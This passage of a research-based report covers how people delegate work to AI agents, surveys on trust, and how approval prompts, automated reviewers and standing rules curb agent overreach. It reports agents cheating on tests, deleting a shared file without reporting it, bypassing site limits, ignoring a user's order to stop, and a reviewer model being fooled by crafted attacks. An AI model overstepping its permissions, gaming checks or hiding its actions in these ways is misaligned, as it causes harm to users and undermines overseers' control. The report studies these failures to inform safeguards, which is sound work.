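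The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI. Cabrera's experiment contains an example of each. People alone identified 81% of the birds and the AI 73%, but together they identified 90%. With the hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

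Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. A person who knows birds can see when the AI has mistaken one species for another, but someone who is almost guessing about hotel reviews has little basis for disagreeing with it. This would also explain why explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, since neither gives a novice an expert's knowledge.

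The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose between fixed options, but gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain was not statistically significant because few experiments tested creative work.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse new experiments. By October 2026, it covered 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The margins of error overlap with those of the earlier study, so the results don't show that the losses have grown, but better models haven't removed them. The 0.35 figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by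 hand at each stage.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this division of work may not be the cause, but the explanation makes sense. Most experiments had a person judge the AI's whole answer, which is hard for anyone with less expertise than the AI. If Ruth's agent calculates the quantities for a menu and she chooses the dishes, neither has to judge the other's work.

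Some recent experiments have found gains even when a person has the final say. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), standard planning software recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a participant made the final decision. This arrangement scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the software with only the model or the software with only a person. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people using GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. They also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve, so they can't just have been copying its answers. But GPT-4o is an old model, and people would have less to add to a newer one.

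### Does checking still pay as AI improves?

If AI keeps improving, all this effort may seem pointless, because checking is worth less when mistakes are rarer. By the formula for when to check, if Ruth's agent gets one order in 20 wrong, a check that costs her $2 is worth making on a $40 mistake. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, the mistake has to cost $2,000, so even a wedding order would barely be worth two minutes of her time. People also miss rare mistakes more easily, which further reduces the value of each check.

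So Ruth should check fewer things as her agent improves, and be especially slow to overrule it on a hunch. In Cabrera's study, participants made the AI's verdicts on hotel reviews less accurate by adding their own. But opening the lease, calling the supplier or redoing a sum gives her evidence the AI may not have had, which can expose a mistake even if her judgment is worse than the AI's.

An AI's accuracy when tested alone can overstate how much it will help the person using it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading language models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do about it. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used whatever they would normally consult. A model that gives excellent answers to complete questions can still fail someone who leaves out an important symptom or misreads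 the reply.

Ruth also has information that her agent would lack even with a better model. The agent may become far better than she is at reading contracts and pricing flour, but it has no record of the phone call in which she promised a bride's mother to leave out the almonds. A quick look at the menu is therefore still worth her time.

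## Which tasks are people willing to hand to an AI agent?

When Ruth asks a chatbot about her lease, she can read the answer, disagree with it and do nothing. If she asks an agent to renegotiate the lease, the agent may make the landlord an offer before she sees the terms. Advice does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent plans the steps and takes them itself, so its user may discover a mistake only from the consequences.

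*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which Anthropic let an AI agent run a small shop for a month. The agent invented payment details, priced items below cost, and let customers talk it into discounts. A shopkeeper who had only asked the AI what to charge could have spotted the low prices before selling anything.

Delegating also requires more decisions in advance. The person has to decide what the agent may do and when it should stop and ask, whereas with advice they only have to decide whether to believe it.

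### Nine areas of life

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 about 45 tasks, five from each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. Answers ran from 0 for "none" to 4 for "the entire amount", with "a moderate amount" at 2.

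| Area | Average answer | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights, making a packing list |
| Communication | 2.37 | Scheduling appointments, translating |
| Learning | 2.26 | Making flashcards, debugging code |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, adjusting the heating |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Tracking a budget, cancelling subscriptions |
| Work | 1.96 | Reviewing job applicants, processing expenses |
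| Physical health | 1.95 | Tracking medication, planning workouts |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories, editing videos |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal, finding ways to cope with stress |

Mental health is the only area where the average amount of AI involvement people wanted differed greatly from the rest, and even there people disagreed a lot. About 32% wanted no AI involvement in the mental health task they saw, while 10% wanted the AI to do all of it. People also disagreed about personal finance, where 19% wanted no help and 17% wanted to hand over everything, even though the average was moderate.

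The names of the areas are also broader than the tasks in them. The communication tasks were drafting messages, translating, summarising conversations, making appointments and dealing with customer service. Consoling a grieving friend was not among them, so the high score for communication is compatible with the earlier finding that people consider AI writing inauthentic in close relationships. On average, fewer than 60 people rated each task, which is too few to rank individual tasks reliably.

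### Trust, privacy and fulfilment

Wheeler and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how each of several factors related to people's answers when the others stayed the same. Trust had the strongest relationship. For each extra point of trust in the agent, on a scale from 1 to 5, people's ratings of how much of the task it should do were 0.47 points higher. In the model, the ratings of someone who trusted the agent completely and someone who didn't trust it at all would differ by almost two points. People also wanted the AI to do more if they wanted it to take the lead, had already used AI for the same task, or expected to save money.

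People rated their trust and their willingness to delegate within a few minutes of each other, so the survey can't show that one caused the other. For example, someone who badly wants to stop doing their expense claims may persuade themselves that the agent is trustworthy.

Once the statistical model controlled for trust and the other factors, people with stronger privacy concerns wanted the AI to do just as much as everyone else did. People worried about privacy most for mental health and personal finance, and least for learning.

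People may still consider privacy when they choose an agent. Kovetz, the cybersecurity expert who won't give any agent his bank details, trusts agents less because of what could happen to his data. If many people reason as he does, privacy concerns lower their trust, and their reluctance appears in the model as an effect of low trust. Survey respondents also didn't have to hand over a password.

People who worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI did the task wanted it to do less. The effect was small, with a predicted gap of about 0.3 points between people who were extremely worried and people who weren't worried at all. A better agent might remove doubts about competence, but it wouldn't necessarily remove this worry. If Ruth became a caterer because she loves inventing menus, an agent that invents excellent menus takes away the part of the job she likes.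 Keeping a journal is a more extreme case, because much of the benefit comes from doing the writing.

Shoppers make similar distinctions. *Talk to my AI agent*, a report by the consulting firm Accenture (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), quotes a participant in Hong Kong who would let an agent buy detergent and plane tickets, but wanted to choose the hotel room and the airline seat because details such as the view mattered to them.

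### Keeping the final decision

Wheeler and colleagues also asked everyone who wanted at least a little AI involvement to describe how the AI should do the task. In about 48% of the usable answers, the AI would carry out the task or take an action, and in 66% it would help or work alongside the person. About a quarter included both. One person wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Another would let an AI cancel a subscription if it provided proof afterwards.

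The researchers conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps the final say. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did. The share of people who want that control is probably higher, because the question asked how the AI should do the task, and someone who assumed they would approve a purchase might not mention it.

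Direct questions about oversight provide better evidence. In EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), a survey of 18,152 people in 23 markets, seven in ten agreed that human oversight remains essential. Accenture asked people in 16 countries how much they would delegate to an agent. About 32% would let an agent choose what to buy within limits such as a budget, if they could approve the choice before paying. Only 9% would let it complete the purchase by itself.

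### An unusually experienced sample

Everyone in Wheeler's survey had used AI before. About 62% viewed it positively, 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable, and more than half used a language model every day. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money.

People like this are probably more willing to delegate than the average American. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, and Webster (2026) reports in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* that experience with AI predicts who is ready to hand over control first. The nine areas may rank in the same order for other people, but the averages are likely too high.

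In the main question, people also had to imagine an AI that could do the whole task, which removes one of the best reasons for refusing. Their choices were hypothetical, so they had no consequences. The median amount people said they would pay for the service as a one-off was $10, but the highest was $200,000.

### Half of Australians would delegate nothing unchecked

The general public was much less enthusiastic in an October 2026 survey. The market research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 Australian adults which of ten common tasks they would let an AI agent do without checking with them first. Half chose none, according to *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026).

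Half of Australians would leave at least one task to an AI agent. The most popular task was adding items to a shopping list, which 25% would allow, followed by negotiating a lower bill (19%), managing a calendar (17%) and booking a restaurant (17%). Only 8% would let an agent book flights or holidays, and 7% would let it buy something.

Age made a large difference. Among people over 55, 65% would allow none of the tasks. Only 12% of them would consider using a personal agent at all, compared with 38% of people under 30. Americans were somewhat more willing than Australians. When Conjointly asked 1,385 Americans the same questions, 40% chose none of the tasks.

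These results only seem to contradict Wheeler's, in which travel came top. Wheeler's travel tasks included packing lists and restaurant recommendations, which carry little risk. People could also give the AI most of a task while still expecting to approve the booking, whereas Conjointly ruled out approval.

### More trusted than a best friend?

Accenture's report opens with a January 2026 survey of 25,590 people, in which 74% said they would trust a personal AI agent over their best friend to buy something for them.

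The claim changed as others repeated it. Hale's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* (2026) reported it under a headline that left out the purchase, which made it seem that most people trust an agent more than their best friend in general. The Diplomat's *Accenture study* (2026) reported that 74% would trust an agent "to assist them with shopping", which is a much weaker claim.

Even the original claim only compares trust in an agent with trust in a best friend. Someone whose best friend is bad with money might trust an agent slightly more to buy her an oven. She would count among the 74%, even if she didn't trust either of them with her card.

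The same survey gives the best evidence that people's answers depend on the question they are asked. The 74% who preferred the agent to their friend and the 9% who would let an agent shop unsupervised come from the same sample in the same month, so country, participants' age and sponsor can't explain the difference. The 9% is also close to the 7% of Australians who would let an agent buy something without approval, so the two surveys roughly agree on similar questions.

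Surveys within Australia show how much the wording and the sample can change the results. *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout* (Tarre, 2026) describes a survey by Commerce and PayPal, and IT Brief Australia describes another by the payments company Worldpay.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said they wanted or would do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce and PayPal | 1,000 online shoppers | Try an AI agent for shopping | 63% |
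| Worldpay | 2,000 consumers | Let an AI assistant help them shop | 34% |
| Conjointly | 1,442 adults | Consider using a personal AI agent | 26% |
| Conjointly | The same adults | Let an agent buy something without approval | 7% |
| Commerce and PayPal | The same online shoppers | Have AI help when they pay | 4% |

The highest and lowest figures both come from the Commerce and PayPal survey. People who already shop online are probably more open to a new way to shop, which may explain part of the 63%. But almost all of the same shoppers wanted to pay without AI.

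The answers on offer matter too. EY let people choose between an AI that acts alone, an AI that only assists, and no AI. For redeeming discounts, 36% chose the AI that acts alone and 45% chose the assistant. For investment decisions, the figures were 14% and 53%. If EY had simply asked whether people would use AI for their investments, the two groups would have merged into a majority of 67%. (EY also asked about sending a digital avatar to online meetings, and 51% wouldn't do it in any form.)

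Sponsors can choose which questions to ask and which answers to advertise, so they rarely need to falsify anything. Accenture, which sells advice to companies preparing for AI, tells brands in its report that consumers are ready and that it is "your move". It put the 74% in large type on the opening page, though it printed the 9% there too. SEON, which sells fraud prevention, emphasised fear in its own survey of 2,026 American adults. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that half the respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, even for a purchase they had requested.

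SEON also found that 68% of Americans use an AI agent at least once a week, while in the previous six months only 16% of the people in EY's survey had used an AI that acts without human intervention. The surveys covered different countries, but a gap this wide suggests that many of SEON's participants counted ordinary chatbots as agents. People who think of an agent as something that answers questions may readily trust one.

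Despite these differences, the surveys consistently show that people are more willing to let an agent save their money than spend it. Negotiating bills came second among Conjointly's ten tasks, redeeming discounts came first in EY's list, and Accenture found that people were most open to delegating negotiation and tasks that follow a purchase. This makes sense because an agent that fails to get a discount usually leaves its user no worse off. Spending may also raise doubts about whether the agent is acting in the user's interest. In a separate EY survey on grocery shopping, 53% worried that AI would encourage them to spend more than they needed to.

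### Students who wished the agent had asked

People imagining an agent may not predict how they would feel about using one. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students try OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students had all used chatbots but had little experience with agents. They worked with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each of five tasks from 1 to 5.

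| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check for missing materials | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

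OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students raised this when the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that users regret an action because they wouldn't have authorised it, not because the agent did it badly.

But the students had authorised it, at least in words, since their task was to have the agent write and send an email. One admitted having "prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written" but still thought the agent should have waited for a review. So the agent didn't overreach in the strict sense of acting outside what the user asked for. Still, people can be unhappy afterwards with an agent that did what they told it to do. Ruth might tell her agent to "reply to the bride's mother" and assume she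 will get to review the reply before it goes out.

The schedule task is a clearer example of overreach. OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file, which eight students hadn't expected. The schedule was useful, but one student complained that the agent hadn't mentioned the extra file.

The study can't show that people mind unauthorised actions more than errors. The email also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may be due to the writing. A better test would compare two agents, one that sends a perfect email without asking and one that asks first but writes a bad email.

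Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust fell because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, not simply because the stakes were high. They note that the assignment check had higher stakes but caused no such drop. In that task, however, the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. The email task was the only one in which the agent acted on the outside world, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which of the task's features mattered. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order.

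The study's firmest result is that the same people can want very different amounts of control over the same agent, depending on the task. The students wanted to approve the email far more than any other task, and the difference is too large to dismiss as chance even with 20 people. The researchers expect that people with less technical knowledge would react more strongly, but this is a guess.

### Users who could do it themselves

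Those students had to use the agent, so their ratings can't show when they would have chosen to. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, gave people the choice. They built a website for managing posts and user accounts and asked 73 students to complete 16 small jobs on it, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only buttons and menus. Another could also tell an AI assistant to do the job. A third had both but was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

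Students did not delegate less when a mistake could destroy something, although the researchers had expected them to. On average, they sent the assistant about 0.39 messages for each deleting or reading job, 0.35 for each creating job and 0.25 for each updating job, and these differences could be due to chance.

How often students used the assistant depended more on the student than on the task. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation. Even in the group that was supposed to rely on the assistant, some students used it for many tasks and others hardly used it at all. Dizon and colleagues hypothesize that some people are generally more inclined to trust machines, but they didn't measure trust.

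Unlike the surveys and the OpenClaw study, their logs record choices that people made while working. But the choices had no real consequences, because the website was built for an experiment, and when students had the assistant delete a user, they were following instructions. The site also took them to the relevant page after the assistant acted, so they didn't face the usual risk of discovering a mistake much later.

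Counting messages is also a crude measure, because a student who carefully specified which user to delete and one who typed the first thing that came to mind would each count as sending one message. Dizon and colleagues therefore call their result on risk inconclusive.

All 16 jobs in this experiment involved similar records on one website, which left little room for the task to make a difference, so the results don't show that tasks matter little. Wheeler's tasks ranged from packing lists to emotional distress, and Pochampally's included one that sent a message to another person. The task would probably have a larger effect in an experiment where students could delegate either a packing list or an apology to a friend.

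The logs also cast doubt on whether delegating saves time, which is a common reason for doing it. Students told to rely on the assistant made about six clicks per job, compared with ten for those without one, but they weren't significantly faster. Pochampally's students mostly agreed that OpenClaw could save them time, and it might on longer jobs, but people can easily assume that a job took less time because it took less effort.

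Dizon and colleagues recommend building safeguards such as previews and confirmation steps into the assistant itself, because designers can't assume that users will hold back when an action is destructive. When the 20 students who used OpenClaw chose the protections they wanted most, 15 picked better previews and 13 picked stronger confirmation prompts.

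## Do AI agents stay within what their users wanted, and do approvals help?

Previews and confirmation prompts help only if agents sometimes do things their users wouldn't want, and if people notice when a prompt describes one of those things. Agents do sometimes act against their users' wishes, some much more than others. The evidence on whether people notice is discouraging.

### Cheating and overreach in 2026

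Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, began publishing its results on 1 December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios, and cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

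OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to how often it cheats.

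These rates are useful for comparing models, but they aren't the chance that Ruth's agent will cheat on a flour order, which also depends on what the agent can access. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, argue that any claim about reliability should apply to a specific setup of an agent, with its particular tools, passwords and limits. An agent that can only read files in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live passwords.

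The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes its cybersecurity tests, in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to get around the rules, sometimes by doing things the rules explicitly prohibited. Yet these two companies do best in Gray Swan's test. The results may differ because of the tasks, since a model that is supposed to break into a system is already looking for unexpected ways in. The institute also tested older models.

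Agents also overstep outside tests designed to catch them. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but stopped giving Claude live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In a small business, a similar mistake would be Ruth's agent submitting her food licence renewal when she had only asked how to renew it.

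The largest collection of complaints comes from Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, which gathered 3,607 reports from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.6% as unauthorised access. A report could have several labels. About 79% described no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, and 3.4% described irreversible or critical harm.

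Nobody has verified these reports, and they can't show how often agents overstep, because people rarely post about a task that went smoothly. The published ones come from sites popular with programmers. Still, they suggest that an agent is more likely to annoy its user by doing too much than by scheming. An overeager agent can be very good at its job, so a record of good work is weak evidence that it will stop where its user wanted.

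### When agents bargain with each other

An agent can also stay within its instructions but serve its user badly, for example by negotiating a poor price. This matters because negotiation is one of the jobs people are most willing to delegate.

In an experiment called Project Deal (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents struck 186 deals, worth more than $4,000 in total, without consulting the employees during the bargaining. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some employees had Claude Opus 4.5 and others had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees with Opus got better deals, but those with Haiku didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

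This is unsurprising, since a seller can't see what price a better agent would have got. The sums were small and the traders were colleagues at an AI company, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the gap would be in a real market. But it does show a kind of failure that an approval prompt would be unlikely to catch. If Ruth's agent asks her to approve $900 for a second-hand mixer, she can check that she wants the mixer and can afford it, but she can't see that the seller would have taken $700.

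*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested AI buyers and sellers bargaining over consumer goods, and also found that some models got much better deals than others. Some mistakes were easier to spot, with buyers sometimes agreeing to pay more than their budget and sellers sometimes going below cost. A payment limit outside the agent's control would stop buyers from overspending, however badly they bargained.

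### Three ways to limit an agent

Telling an agent what not to do is the simplest way to limit it, but doesn't guarantee that it will comply. One safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox without asking and didn't stop when she told it to.

Developers therefore put a check between the agent's decision and the action itself. There are three common designs:

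- **Approving each action.** The agent stops, describes what it is about to do, and waits for the user to allow or deny it.
- **Automated review.** Another AI model checks each action. It lets safe ones through and either blocks the others or refers them to the user.
- **Standing rules.** The user decides in advance which kinds of action the agent may always take, which it must ask about, and which it may never take.

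Standing rules gave the weakest protection in the first careful comparison, even though they look like the best of the three options. They would spare Ruth a hundred prompts a day without leaving the decisions to another AI, and she could set them calmly on a Sunday evening instead of while she is baking.

### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport, and tidied their travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

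One group approved or denied all 18 actions. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance; it let eight run and referred ten to the participant. The third group first set standing rules, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside these rules and ran without a prompt.

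| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (margin of error about 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. The assistant completed most of the necessary actions in all three groups.

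The rules did little because participants mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. When the assistant then asked, they tended to say yes. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

This explains how the overreach got through, but not why people with standing rules did worse than people who had to approve everything. An "ask" rule produces an identically worded prompt, yet people with standing rules approved all seven overreach actions more often.

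| Overreach action | Approved when approving each action | Approved with automated review | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
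| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

This may be partly because the people most opposed to an action had already chosen "never", so they didn't see the prompt. But that can't explain the whole gap. Even if participants had seen and refused every overreach action that their rules settled automatically, the group would have blocked only 46%, well below 59.6%. Setting the rules may also have made people feel they had already taken precautions, but this is a guess, because Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons.

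Some of the participants with standing rules joined late, when Yan was recruiting only for that group, so their assignment wasn't random. Among the people recruited earlier, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of them had standing rules.

### Was the overreach unwanted?

Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the user wanted it. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, and someone offered $12 travel insurance may reasonably decide to buy it. Approving these actions is a mistake only if the person would have preferred that the agent not take them.

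There is some evidence that they would have. Before the simulated day, participants had said what they would want in similar cases. On 56 occasions, someone with an "ask" rule was asked to approve the sort of overreach they had earlier said the assistant should never do, and they approved it 24 times. They may have changed their minds or approved without thinking, but it seems unlikely that many had reconsidered whether an assistant should read their private messages.

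Private information is also where a firm rule would have worked best. None of the day's tasks required access to it, so "never" wouldn't have blocked anything necessary, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. If all 35 had, and everything else had stayed the same, the group would have blocked about 54% of overreach instead of 40%. They couldn't have known when they set the rule that the tasks wouldn't require private information. Elsewhere, "never" blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

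The automated review identified overreach better than its score reflects. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participant, along with only three necessary ones, but participants then approved 46% of the overreach. Refusing everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have left the traveller without a ride to the airport.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, and none of the ratings differed reliably between the groups. This is worrying for anyone who judges a permission system by user satisfaction.

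The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages, so people had little reason to be careful. The four categories were also broad. "Sending" covers both a receipt and a reply to a bride's mother, so Ruth may be unable to give one answer for it. With narrower categories, people might have chosen "ask" less often.

A rule also works only if the system applying it recognises the actions it covers. In the experiment, Yan had sorted the actions by hand. In a separate test, a language model sorted software tools into categories from their descriptions, and a "never" rule based on its labels failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. So even a "never" rule may let some actions through if an AI decides what counts as deleting or spending.

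### Clicking "approve" out of habit

Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts. Programmers who use coding agents can see hundreds in a day, and their experience shows what might happen to Ruth after a few months. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people's tendency to stop paying close attention to what they approve.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since few people like to admit carelessness. One interviewee felt that constant requests defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click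 something".

People looked more closely at some requests than others. About 77% did so when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is sensible, provided they notice which requests are unusual. An order for 250 kilos of flour instead of 25 would be much easier to miss than the request one interviewee's agent made to delete the computer's entire C drive.

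Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people notice dangerous permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, and at some point replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

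The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for, and they weren't working on their own projects. People would probably take more care with their own files. Still, the decline within a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue, and 17% is a poor starting point. Reducing the number of prompts might prevent the decline, but it wouldn't be enough to make people careful.

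### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users often stop approving each action an agent takes. Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent, found that new users let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps versus 5% for new users.

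Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The study, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that trust builds gradually. It also notes that the product asked for approval by default, so some users may have taken a while to set it up the way they liked. People who reach 750 sessions were also happy enough to continue, so the figures may partly reflect who stayed.

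The higher interruption rate is mildly reassuring, because someone who had stopped paying attention wouldn't interrupt. But it doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, or how much they missed.

Interrupting an agent also works better in programming than in catering. A programmer can watch an agent change a file and restore the old version if it makes a mistake. If Ruth's agent sends a bride's mother the wrong price, it is too late for Ruth to interrupt.

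### Letting another AI check

Anthropic used its findings to justify replacing most approval prompts with automated review, which it made the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In the test with professional testers, the reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that the model had let through, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

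Anthropic was testing its own product, and the evidence for it outside that experiment is weaker. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But users had chosen which mode to work in, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier jobs. The percentages also don't show how often harm occurs overall, because they cover only flagged sessions.

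The company also commissioned a test of whether malicious text on a web page or in a file could hijack the agent, which is the danger Ruth faces from an email about a bargain oven. With automated review, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models. Without it, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection comes from the models themselves. In another test, the reviewing model missed 7% of attacks designed to fool it, even after Anthropic had improved it.

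An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and it did much better than people in these tests. But it is better at recognising actions that would be dangerous for almost anyone than actions that only Ruth would have reason to object to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What Ruth could allow, ask about or forbid

These findings suggest Ruth should use "ask" sparingly. A prompt protects her only if she reads it, and she is more likely to read three a day than sixty. She should cover as much as she can with narrow rules that allow or forbid an action outright. Yan similarly suggests rules for particular recipients or amounts, such as letting an agent message one person freely but requiring it to ask before writing to anyone new.

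| Kind of action | Possible rule | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Reading email from customers and suppliers | Allow | The provider handles her customers' details, and a fraudster can write to the agent |
| Reading bank letters and medical email | Never | The agent won't notice a double charge or plan around an appointment |
| Drafting replies | Allow | Time to read and correct them |
| Sending receipts to existing customers | Allow | An occasional wrong email that she can't take back |
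| Sending quotes, apologies or anything to a new contact | Ask | A minute or two each, and slower replies while she is cooking |
| Repeating a small order from her usual mill | Allow | An occasional wrong delivery |
| Placing a large order or using a new supplier | Ask | Time, and some missed bargains |
| Buying equipment | Never | She has to buy her own oven |

Salerno and colleagues surveyed people who use coding agents for a living, and 98% were more willing to grant requests that only read something. But 59% would never let an agent see their email or other personal information, which is the first thing a personal agent such as Muse or a dot needs. Blocking the agent from the most private messages is a reasonable compromise, though Ruth may have to do it by keeping them in an account she never connects, since none of ChatGPT's four permission levels is a plain "never".

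Drafting is the safest task to allow, because nothing happens until someone sends the draft. It also makes it easier for Ruth to decide whether to send the email, because the approval prompt can show her the finished text and the recipient instead of just "Allow the agent to send a message?" Showing users the draft first would also prevent most of the regret that students felt when OpenClaw sent an email they had asked for but hadn't seen.

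Whether a purchase is worth checking depends on how well Ruth checks. If her agent gets one order in 20 wrong, a $2 check that catches every mistake is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than $40. If the check catches only 5% of mistakes, a mistake would have to cost more than $800. Asking her about every bag of flour would therefore waste her time and make her careless about the weddings. She can't yet avoid these prompts if she uses a dot, because OpenAI requires a security check for every purchase.

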